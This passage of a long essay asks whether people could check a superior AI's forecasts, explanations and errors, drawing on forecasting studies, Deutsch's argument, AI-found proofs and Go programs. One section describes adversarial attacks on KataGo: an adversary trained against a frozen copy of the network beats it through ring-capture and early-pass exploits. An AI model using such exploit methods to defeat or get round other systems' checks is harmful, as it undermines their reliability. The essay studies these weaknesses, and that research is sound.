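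His forecast of a large AI lead should still be testable fairly soon. According to an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, bots gain 0.9 points a month on this scale. At that rate, they would go from about 30 in summer 2026 to about 52 two years later, well above the Pros. A plateau near 35 would support Reeves, though a shared weakness in the bots' methods could also cause it.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

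Many important predictions cover years. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues organised a large test of such predictions, the Fragile Families Challenge, and published the results in 2020. It used data from a study that had followed the families of children born in large American cities around 2000.

The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades and "grit" (a measure of persistence), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. Teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on families they had held back. In all, 160 teams submitted entries, and many used complex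 machine-learning methods.

A team's score was the share of squared error it removed compared with predicting the average for everyone, so a perfect prediction would score 1. The best entries scored only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was 11% smaller than from predicting the average.

The best entries were only slightly better than a model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine.

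On the same scale, the 2010 study's football market predicted the final margin with 16% less squared error than its baseline, and the film market predicted the logarithm of revenue with 88% less. Predicting children's grades from the survey was therefore about as hard as predicting football margins, while predicting film revenue was far easier.

Salganik and colleagues also found that the error depended much more on which family a team was predicting than on which method it used. All the teams had the same data, so if the survey missed something important about a family, every method would tend to get that family wrong. The similar errors might therefore reflect gaps in the data rather than a ceiling on prediction.

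To find out what had gone wrong, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and published their analysis in 2024 as *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*. They distinguish the error that would remain even with the best possible use of the survey from the error that comes from learning imperfectly from a limited number of families. The first kind can arise because the survey didn't ask about something, measured it badly, or ended before it happened. They conclude that we should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

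This partly answers the question about poor data and a low ceiling. A survey that ends at age nine can't record a parent's death in an accident when the child is 12, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen it. But a better survey could have recorded that a teacher had already noticed a child losing interest in school. A superintelligent reasoner limited to the same files could remove only the learning error, though there was probably a lot of it, because the teams had about six variables for every family whose outcomes they could see. The Challenge therefore shows how well 160 teams could do with one survey, but it doesn't establish the ceiling for predicting children's lives.

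### Why a limit on foresight doesn't settle the size of the lead

Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that uncertainty limits intelligence and that reducing the uncertainty in a model takes exponentially more computation. On this view, extra intelligence would soon improve predictions too little to justify the computation it needs.

Sotala replied that forecasting tournaments don't show better prediction taking so much more effort, at least among people. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably weren't considering vastly more factors than everyone else. This is evidence that ordinary forecasters were far from the limit of predictability, but it doesn't show how close the superforecasters came.

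Sotala's case for better-than-human prediction relies on what psychologists know about the human mind. People's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps, while computer models can handle thousands of variables. The size of the birth canal and the energy that brain cells need also limit human brains, and these limits have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be. It would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level our biology allows. This is a good reason to expect that a superintelligence could predict better than humans, but it doesn't show how much better.

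The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible. As an example of something no one could have foreseen, they say the twentieth century would have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They also cite a study in which experts did no better at such forecasting than untrained newspaper readers.

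Sotala accepts that some events are unpredictable but notes that their consequences may still be predictable. A forecaster who couldn't foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 might still have predicted whether the United States would threaten the Taliban afterwards. What can be predicted also changes over time. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork before modern meteorology, and an AI might find useful clues in other fields where people see none.

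A simple example shows how Lawrence and Sotala could both be right. Suppose a forecaster's skill is 100% for perfect foresight and zero for someone who knows only how often such events happen. If one forecaster's skill halves with every 100 days of lead time and another's halves with every 300, their skill is 93% and 98% at 10 days, 19% and 57% at 240 days, and practically zero and 3% at 1,500 days. Better forecasting helps most at intermediate distances, so testing forecasters only on easy short-range questions or nearly unpredictable long-range ones would not show how large the advantage can be.

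### How to measure a ceiling

The limit on how well real events can be predicted is hard to measure because each event happens only once. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70% and a forecaster says 60%. The mistake adds 0.01 to the average Brier score, but luck changes the score by far more on any single question. The expected penalty reaches twice its standard error after about 340 independent questions of this kind, or about 3,700 if the forecaster says 67%.

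Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, find the true chances of events directly by replaying a simulated world many times. They run a game or a disease model to a certain point, save it and write a report on the state of the world. They then continue from the saved state 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city burns down in 20 of those runs, its chance of burning down is about 2%.

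This lets them calculate the Brier penalty for misstating a chance, $(q-p)^2$, without waiting for outcomes. They call this penalty the excess score.

Twenty-four language models were tested, mostly at the lowest reasoning settings available. In Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete, their average excess on questions with true chances between 5% and 95% was 0.141, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 38 percentage points. The best model's excess was 0.103. Using the average chance of the same kind of event in other games gave an excess of 0.074, better than every model. In a city simulator, the models gave average probabilities of 5% to 30% to rare events whose true chances averaged 1.5%.

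These figures may overstate the distance to the ceiling. The true chances come from the complete saved state of the game, but the models saw only a report on it, so some of the excess may come from facts the report left out. Finding the ceiling for a forecaster who has only the report would require replaying many different games that all fit it.

The disease simulator provides clearer evidence that the models could have done better with the same information. When nobody in the simulation received a vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast made with standard epidemic equations from the report alone, so the other 17 had not made full use of the report.

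It is less certain that results from simulated worlds carry over to real ones, but Lee and colleagues found one fault that appears in both. On long-range Freeciv questions, the models gave figures that outcomes should have exceeded at most 25% of the time, but outcomes exceeded them 56% of the time on average. The models made the same kind of mistake when forecasting historical measles cases in the United States.

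The study didn't include human forecasters. If superforecasters answered the same questions from the same reports, researchers could compare their excess scores with those of the best AI systems. If an AI system did better, that would prove that the superforecasters' predictions about those worlds could be improved. Replaying the games that fit each report would show how much further predictions could improve.

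## Whether people could understand a superior reasoner's explanations

People can use a Brier score to measure a forecaster's accuracy without knowing how it reached its answers. But an explanation is useful only to people who can follow it well enough to work out what would happen under changed conditions. If a superintelligent reasoner's explanations were too hard for people to understand, they could still benefit from its predictions but would have to take its reasons on trust.

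The astronomer Martin Rees suggests that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, rejects this idea in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch's argument has five steps. Some come from the book, and he explained others when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in *David Deutsch* why artificial minds would not be fundamentally more intelligent than people.

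1. *Progress comes from good explanations.* A good explanation accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary, according to a summary of the book called *Book Review*. In Greek myth, winter comes because a bargain forces the goddess Persephone to spend part of each year in the underworld. A different goddess or a different bargain would explain winter just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis leaves no such freedom, because changing the angle changes the seasons it predicts. It also explains facts that its inventors may not have known, such as why the seasons are reversed south of the equator and why the summer sun shines at midnight near the poles.
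2. *Computation is universal.* Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Human brains are general-purpose computers in this sense.
3. *People are universal explainers.* A mind that can create explanations in the way people do can create and understand any explanation that any other mind can. Special hardware would make no difference. If some part of an alien's brain gave it extra mathematical insight, that part would itself be a computer, and another computer could do the same job.
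4. *People can add speed and memory.* They already do so with pencils and computers. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
5. *A superintelligence would therefore not be different in kind.* It could be faster than people and remember more, but it could not have explanations that people are inherently unable to understand.

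The third step is the most doubtful. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay by a supporter, derives it from the Church–Turing thesis, the principle behind the second step. But running somebody else's program is very different from creating or understanding an explanation. A patient person could work through a chess program by hand and play the move it selects without knowing why the move is good.

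A defender of Deutsch who writes as alanf replies that Deutsch never equated being a universal explainer with being a universal computer. The book does treat a universal explainer as something more, but then the Church–Turing thesis can't establish the third step on its own.

Deutsch also argues that if only superhuman minds could explain some things, we might as well go back to believing in gods like Persephone. But quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't understand it. He would answer that chimpanzees don't create explanations at all, while humans acquired the full ability in a single jump. He accepts that there could be intermediate levels of this ability, but he knows of no plausible argument for them and "tentatively" assumes there are none.

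Patel questioned this by pointing to differences between people. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults struggled with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether those adults could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, apart from cases of brain damage, such people lack knowledge rather than brainpower. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak, because they had to emigrate.

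Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adults may treat such twins alike because of some trait researchers haven't identified. That is possible, but he offered no evidence. The twin studies don't refute him either. They show that people differ in how well they do on tests, which can be true even if everyone could eventually understand the same explanations.

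### An explanation of a billion steps

Other critics accept that people may be universal in principle but doubt that this matters much in practice. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) points out that two universal computers can still differ enormously in what they can do, because no real machine has unlimited memory or time. Some problems are also computable but intractable, meaning that a method for solving them exists but would take far too long. Deutsch concedes this, and told Patel that there are many travelling salesman problems that people couldn't solve within the age of the universe.

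Suppose a superintelligent reasoner's explanation had a billion steps. A person who read one step a second without stopping would need about 32 years to finish it, and someone who read for eight hours a day would need about 95. A reader who misunderstood one step in a million would still misunderstand a thousand steps. A thousand people reading nonstop could share the work and finish in about 12 days, but none would have followed the whole explanation.

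Whether a person could understand an explanation with a billion steps depends on how it is organised. Suppose every thousand steps establish one intermediate result, and every thousand of those results establish a larger one. The top level would then have a thousand steps, which a person could read in 17 minutes at one second per step. Following a single point down through all three levels would take 50 minutes. Most long human explanations are organised this way. For example, an engineer can understand how an aircraft flies without knowing how every bolt was made.

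Some arguments have no known summary short enough for a person to follow. In 2016, the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that however someone colours the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, there will always be three numbers of the same colour that satisfy $a^2+b^2=c^2$. Their proof took up 200 terabytes, which would take a person about six million years to read at one byte a second. A computer could check it, but it contains no short explanation of why this first becomes unavoidable at 7,825.

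Deutsch replies to all such examples that people can add hardware. Patel doubted that people could easily expand the speed and memory of their brains. Also, if a computer works through a billion steps and prints the conclusion, the person reading it knows the answer but not the reasons. If engineers could connect the extra memory to a brain so closely that it became part of the person's own thinking, that person might understand the explanation, but everyone else would be no better able to follow it. In the same way, a five-year-old can't follow an explanation of how semiconductors work, even if the same child will understand it at 25.

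alanf asks what could limit human understanding if memory and speed do not. One possible answer is that a brain might lack the right method for creating some kinds of explanation, even if it had room to run that method. People would have trouble noticing this gap, since they can't list the ideas they are unable to have. They might see signs of it, though, if a reasoner kept making excellent predictions and nobody could learn to follow its reasons despite having plenty of time and help.

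Deutsch and his critics are partly answering different questions. He may be right that people could understand anything with unlimited time and better hardware, but the critics are right that this wouldn't help someone who has to decide next month whether to act on an explanation. For that person, a large enough difference in speed would have the same practical effect as a difference in kind.

People also don't always need to find an explanation themselves to check or understand it. Finding an explanation means being the first to produce it. Checking it means confirming that it is correct, which can be much easier. For example, someone who needs minutes to factor 8,051 can check the answer, 83 times 97, in seconds. Understanding an explanation means knowing why it works well enough to apply it to a new case. Three recent discoveries by AI systems show how much these abilities can differ.

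### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero is very strong at chess, but it produces only moves and numerical evaluations, with no reasons that a player could read. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of AlphaZero's ideas and teach them to top players.

AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. Before it moves, it compares the continuation it rates highest with worse ones. The researchers looked for patterns in the numbers that were consistently stronger in the top-rated continuation than in the worse ones, or consistently weaker if AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something. They called each pattern a concept and found example positions in which it separated good continuations from bad ones.

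They then kept only the concepts that were both teachable and new, which were fewer than one in 50. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of the concept's examples and checked whether it chose better moves in the others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether it matched patterns from AlphaZero's games better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

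Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
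|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), adds that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose a different one. The scores may therefore understate what the players had learned.

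In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where it attacked a knight and tempted Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster understood the point of the bishop move after seeing AlphaZero's analysis, which is a full explanation because it covers what would happen under changed conditions. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

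The evidence that people learned the concepts themselves is weaker. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the numbers of concepts on which players improved and worsened imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they suggest. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions from AlphaZero's games, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players.

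The grandmasters missed most of these ideas on their own but could often follow them once they had seen them. The researchers couldn't say exactly what the positions for a concept had in common, so nobody could write the concept down as a rule, even if the players learned it. The study also doesn't show whether people could learn the many concepts it discarded because an AI system had trouble learning them.

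### Where the seeds came from

Some explanations are hard to find but easy to check and understand. In 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves, which are equations that computers use to create digital signatures. Each of the main curves comes from a "seed", a string of 160 bits. A standard scrambling procedure turns the seed into part of the equation, so nobody can pick an equation and work backwards to a seed. But someone could try huge numbers of seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness.

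The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that cryptographers had some reason to be suspicious, since the agency had put a secret weakness into a different standard. The best available account came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. He recalled, as quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), that the seeds came from scrambling a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Nobody could remember the exact words, and in 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward to anyone who could find them.

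In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's Claude model. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee didn't mention the joke and that Claude found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator whose starting value was the time on a computer's clock.

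People looking for a joke could have searched forever without success, just as Galileo could not explain the tides while he ruled out the Moon. Testing the correct hypothesis did not require an extraordinary amount of computation. Trying 10,000 seeds for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 would take about 630 billion attempts, which a modern computer could probably finish in a day or so.

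Anyone who knows the answer can check it much faster. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own program to do so. Starting the generator with the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 and taking its output 20 bytes at a time gives the published seed for the widely used P-256 curve on the 1,842nd try. Coincidence can't explain the match, because even 630 billion attempts would have only about a $4\times10^{-37}$ chance of producing a given 160-bit seed.

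The explanation also makes it possible to work out how much freedom the NSA had to choose a weak curve. Valsorda generously assumes that the agency could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed. That gives about a billion options:

$$63{,}000{,}000\times 16\approx 10^9\approx 2^{30}.$$

The best-known proposal for how the agency might have hidden a weakness required about $2^{70}$ options, a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the discovery rules out that method.

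People can therefore check and understand this explanation, even though they had failed to find it themselves. They also know it is incomplete, because the generator produces about twice as many suitable seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda says nobody has found a good reason why the agency skipped the others. The origin of the seeds also doesn't prove that the curves are secure. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms.

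Few explanations are this easy to check. If a superintelligent reasoner explained why a country had fallen into recession, people could not test the explanation by seeing whether it reproduced a 160-bit number.

### A proof that people could follow

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, even one that is long and hard to understand, if someone writes it in a suitable language. This happened in November 2026 with a conjecture that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2008. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved it with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run.

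The conjecture concerns how much of a long random string of zeros and ones a computer must read to answer a yes-or-no question about it. An ordinary computer reads one bit with each look, while a quantum computer can spread each look over many bits. If the quantum computer takes $T$ looks, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, which is a sum of terms, each a number multiplied by at most $2T$ of the bits. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum computer if it can estimate this probability from only a few bits.

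PSI illustrates this with a string of four bits and the polynomial

$$f(x)=0.1+0.5\,x_4+0.2\,x_1x_2+0.1\,x_3.$$

The influence of a bit is the change in $f$ when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all possible strings. Flipping the fourth bit always changes $f$ by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping the first bit changes $f$ by 0.2, but only when the second bit is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The second bit's influence is also 0.02, and the third's is 0.01. An ordinary computer should therefore read the fourth bit first. If it is 0, the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and if it is 1, between 0.6 and 0.9.

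Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if the probability varies much from string to string, at least one bit has a fairly large influence, however long the string is. An ordinary computer could then keep reading the most influential bit until the probability hardly depends on the rest. They had already shown that if the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can answer yes-or-no questions about nearly all random strings without needing exponentially more looks than a quantum computer.

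Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, accepted PSI's proof. Human readers are less reliable. In 2019, two mathematicians announced a 19-page proof of the same conjecture. Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked "very approachable and clear", but it turned out to be wrong. People who rely on Lean still need to understand the statement it has checked, but not the proof.

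Some people do understand the new proof. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August, read it and wrote an exposition for other experts. They told PSI that it combines several lines of earlier work "in a rather magical way". They probably found it easier to follow because they already knew much of the background. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he didn't yet understand the proof. He believed it because Lean had accepted it and human experts had gone through it.

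He also thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. The case therefore supports Deutsch only modestly. It shows that people can understand a proof an AI system found first, but not that they could understand one far beyond anything they might have found themselves.

People may also misapply a theorem they know is true. A computer scientist announced on X that the proof ended "the dream of quantum supremacy", the hope that quantum computers can far outperform ordinary ones. Aaronson explained that the proof rules out only one kind of advantage, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. The best-known quantum method for factoring large numbers is unaffected because it relies on a repeating pattern, which a random string almost never has.

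### Proofs that arrive faster than people can read them

Other AI proofs have been harder to follow. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how closely any fast method can approximate the best solution to many problems. Lean had accepted that proof too. But the next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the new proofs appeared to have been understood by any human yet.

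His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and it relied on a new recursive code that she called "some alien craziness". She suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

People may still be able to understand the proof, even though she struggled with it. She had been reading it for less than a day, and some of her complaints were about the writing, which an author can improve. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one part of the proof established, it put together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. A reasoner that can find a proof may also be able to reorganise it into shorter pieces that people can follow.

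The number of proofs could be a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of any one of them. If four specialists needed a month to understand each of the 372 results, they would need 31 years to get through them all. More specialists could share the work, but few people have the right background for any given problem. By November, Aaronson was wondering whether mathematicians would ever have time to understand all the new solutions.

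AI systems could speed this up by writing expositions, as Blanc and his colleagues did by hand. If an exposition contained a mistake, Lean's certificate would still guarantee the theorem, but readers could get a wrong idea of why the theorem is true. They would most likely discover this when the idea failed on a new problem.

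## Whether people could find a superior reasoner's errors: markets and Go

People who relied on a superintelligent reasoner's predictions might be unable to spot its mistakes in advance, even if it was often wrong. No program can verify a forecast the way the proof checker Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands.

### Errors that nobody can foresee

Yudkowsky calls a predictor epistemically efficient if people can't foresee the direction of its errors. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, his example is estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Even a superintelligence couldn't know the exact number. But we shouldn't expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning we used and lower the estimate itself.

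We can write this as a condition. Let $X$ be the true number, $\hat X$ the machine's estimate, and $H$ everything a person knows, including that estimate. The machine is efficient relative to that person if

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat X - X \mid H]=0.$$

The estimate may be far off, but as far as the person can tell, its errors average out to zero. For a yes-or-no event, the condition means that when the machine's forecast is 70%, the chance is still 70% given everything the person knows. If their knowledge supported 80%, changing the forecast to 80% would improve the average Brier score by 0.01, the square of the 10-point gap.

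A predictor can be efficient relative to one person and not another. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* (If Anyone Builds It) illustrates this with the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. When he makes a move that looks bad, most people should doubt their own analysis, but the chess program Stockfish can find real mistakes in his play. Being a little better than someone isn't enough to be efficient relative to them. A moderately stronger player wins most games but still makes blunders that the weaker player correctly recognises.

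An efficient predictor doesn't need complete knowledge. Someone who gives a 70% chance of drawing a red ball from the bag is efficient relative to anyone who knows only the proportions.

A better average score doesn't make a predictor efficient either. Suppose a machine and a person answer 1,000 questions, and lower scores are better. On 950 of the questions, the machine averages 0.05 and the person 0.20. On the other 50, the machine gives a 99% chance to events that never happen, while the person gives them 10%. Overall, the machine averages about 0.10 and the person about 0.19. But if the person can recognise those 50 questions, they can use their own forecasts there and the machine's everywhere else, and average about 0.05, half the machine's overall score.

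### What a share price has in common with a superior mind

Yudkowsky's main real-world comparison is with the short-term prices of heavily traded shares. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he loves the Super Mario games. The sellers have also heard of Super Mario, so the price already reflects the games' popularity.

Suppose some traders did learn something that made the shares likely to be worth $16.29 in a month, 10% more than the current price. They could expect to make $1.48 on each share, so they would keep buying and push the price up until little profit was left. The new price could still turn out to be much too high or too low, but the uncle would have no way of knowing which.

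Even a long record of profits can be misleading. A trader who makes $1 a month for 99 months and loses $99 in the hundredth has gained nothing, but for eight years he seemed to have found an error in market prices that he could reliably exploit.

The comparison is imperfect even for markets. Some people made good money by foreseeing how COVID lockdowns would affect share prices before other traders did. The expected change in share prices also isn't exactly zero, because prices tend to rise over the long run to compensate investors for taking risks.

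A company's shares can be efficiently priced even when the company is badly run. Arbital notes that a share price often jumps when the company fires its chief executive, even though many traders had known for years that keeping him was a mistake. They couldn't profit by correcting the mistake, because they had no power to fire him. The earlier price may have been a fair forecast of how the company would do under him.

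A more important difference is that markets reward people for correcting errors, and a single machine has no such mechanism. A share price reflects what people know because anyone who finds an error in it can make money by trading on it. If an engineer notices that a machine's forecasts of bridge repairs are always too optimistic, the forecasts will stay too optimistic until she tells the machine or it finds the error itself.

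### An argument that a superintelligence must be efficient

A commenter on Arbital offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. The proof assumes that a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about and is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. If a human could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too and would already have corrected it, so no human could predict an error that remains.

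An accurate reasoner presumably corrects the biases it knows about, but there are exceptions. A forecaster whose employer punishes missed storms more than false alarms has a reason to announce a higher chance of storms than it believes. Another exception is Ismael's box, which always flashes the colour that the predictor didn't enter. The predictor can know that its entry will be wrong but can't prevent it.

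The assumption that a superintelligence predicts its own errors better than humans do is less well supported. The commenter says this is true by definition. It is if we define a superintelligence as better than humans at every task, but then we can't tell from the proof whether a mind that merely reasons much faster and more accurately would qualify. Being better at a task also usually means being better on average, while the proof requires the superintelligence to foresee every error that any human can foresee.

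A superior reasoner could miss an error that a human would catch, either because the human knows a fact that it doesn't or because it has ruled out the right hypothesis. Galileo was surely a better reasoner than most sailors, but his theory predicted only one high tide a day, and any sailor on a coast with two could have told him it was wrong. Yudkowsky recognises this, and says that an efficient agent must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that humans use.

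### A Go program that amateurs can understand and defeat

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, is far better than people on average but not efficient. It became superhuman by playing against itself. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for KataGo's weaknesses by training a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's network to see which moves it favoured but could not look inside the network. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

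An early adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new adversary, which exploited a deeper flaw. This adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, which decided the game.

The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. Yet the adversary is bad at Go in general and loses to human amateurs.

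KataGo also estimates its chance of winning as it plays. In these games, its estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A forecaster who said 99% every time would have averaged a Brier score of about 0.95. A spectator who knew the adversary's record could have predicted that KataGo's estimate was too high, and would have averaged about 0.03 by saying 3% every time.

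People can exploit the flaw too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs.

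### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original adversary, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that new adversaries could still beat the repaired versions. They also tried two repairs of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

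| Version attacked | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with ring practice, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

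All the attacks in the table use some kind of ring. The variations look alike to people, who find them about equally easy to defend against, but a program that has learned to resist one often loses to another. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore positions that both sides misjudge. They also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, but at a setting where KataGo examined only 512 positions per move.

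The repairs did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. KataGo has kept training since then, but *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) and its other release notes since mid-2024 don't announce a fix for the ring weakness. An experimental feature from October 2025 lets the program remember a good move it had overlooked when it goes back to analyse earlier positions, but it has to find the move first.

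In ordinary play, even the best human needs a head start against KataGo. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it with a two-stone advantage. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5 points.

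Shin won the second game by protecting his early lead. According to the newspaper, when an AI program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent can be almost certain that it has a good reply ready, so strong players try to avoid fights. People should treat an efficient opponent this way, and doing so is good advice against KataGo in most positions, but it is wrong when KataGo has built a ring that is about to be captured.

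KataGo therefore shows that a reasoner can be far better than people on average and still make errors that people can foresee, but a superintelligent reasoner might not have similar flaws. KataGo's network stays fixed during a match, while a more general mind could probably work out what had gone wrong after losing one ring. People also needed a program's help to find the flaw. KataGo came out in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses until they trained a program against a frozen copy. Flaws would be much harder to find in a reasoner that nobody could copy and test this way.

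### Mixing human and machine forecasts

We can test whether a machine's forecasts of world events are efficient by mixing them with human forecasts and checking whether the mixture scores better than the machine's forecasts alone.

Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, $q$ the machine's probability and $h$ the person's. A mixture moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from $q$ to $h$. If the machine is efficient relative to the person, its error $Y-q$ averages zero whatever the person says, and the average Brier score of the mixture is

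$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-q)^2\big]+w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h-q)^2\big].$$

The second term can't be negative, so mixing in the person's forecast can't improve the score. If the two forecasts are typically 20 points apart, a half-and-half mixture worsens the score by 0.01. If a mixture does better than the machine on new questions, the machine wasn't efficient, because the person's forecast contained information the machine hadn't used. The person's forecast can help even if it is less accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can improve a combined forecast more than a stronger one whose forecasts duplicate theirs.

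Market prices are a convenient human forecast to use, and few AI systems can beat them alone, as Dominus found on ForecastBench. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested mixtures on two sets of questions:

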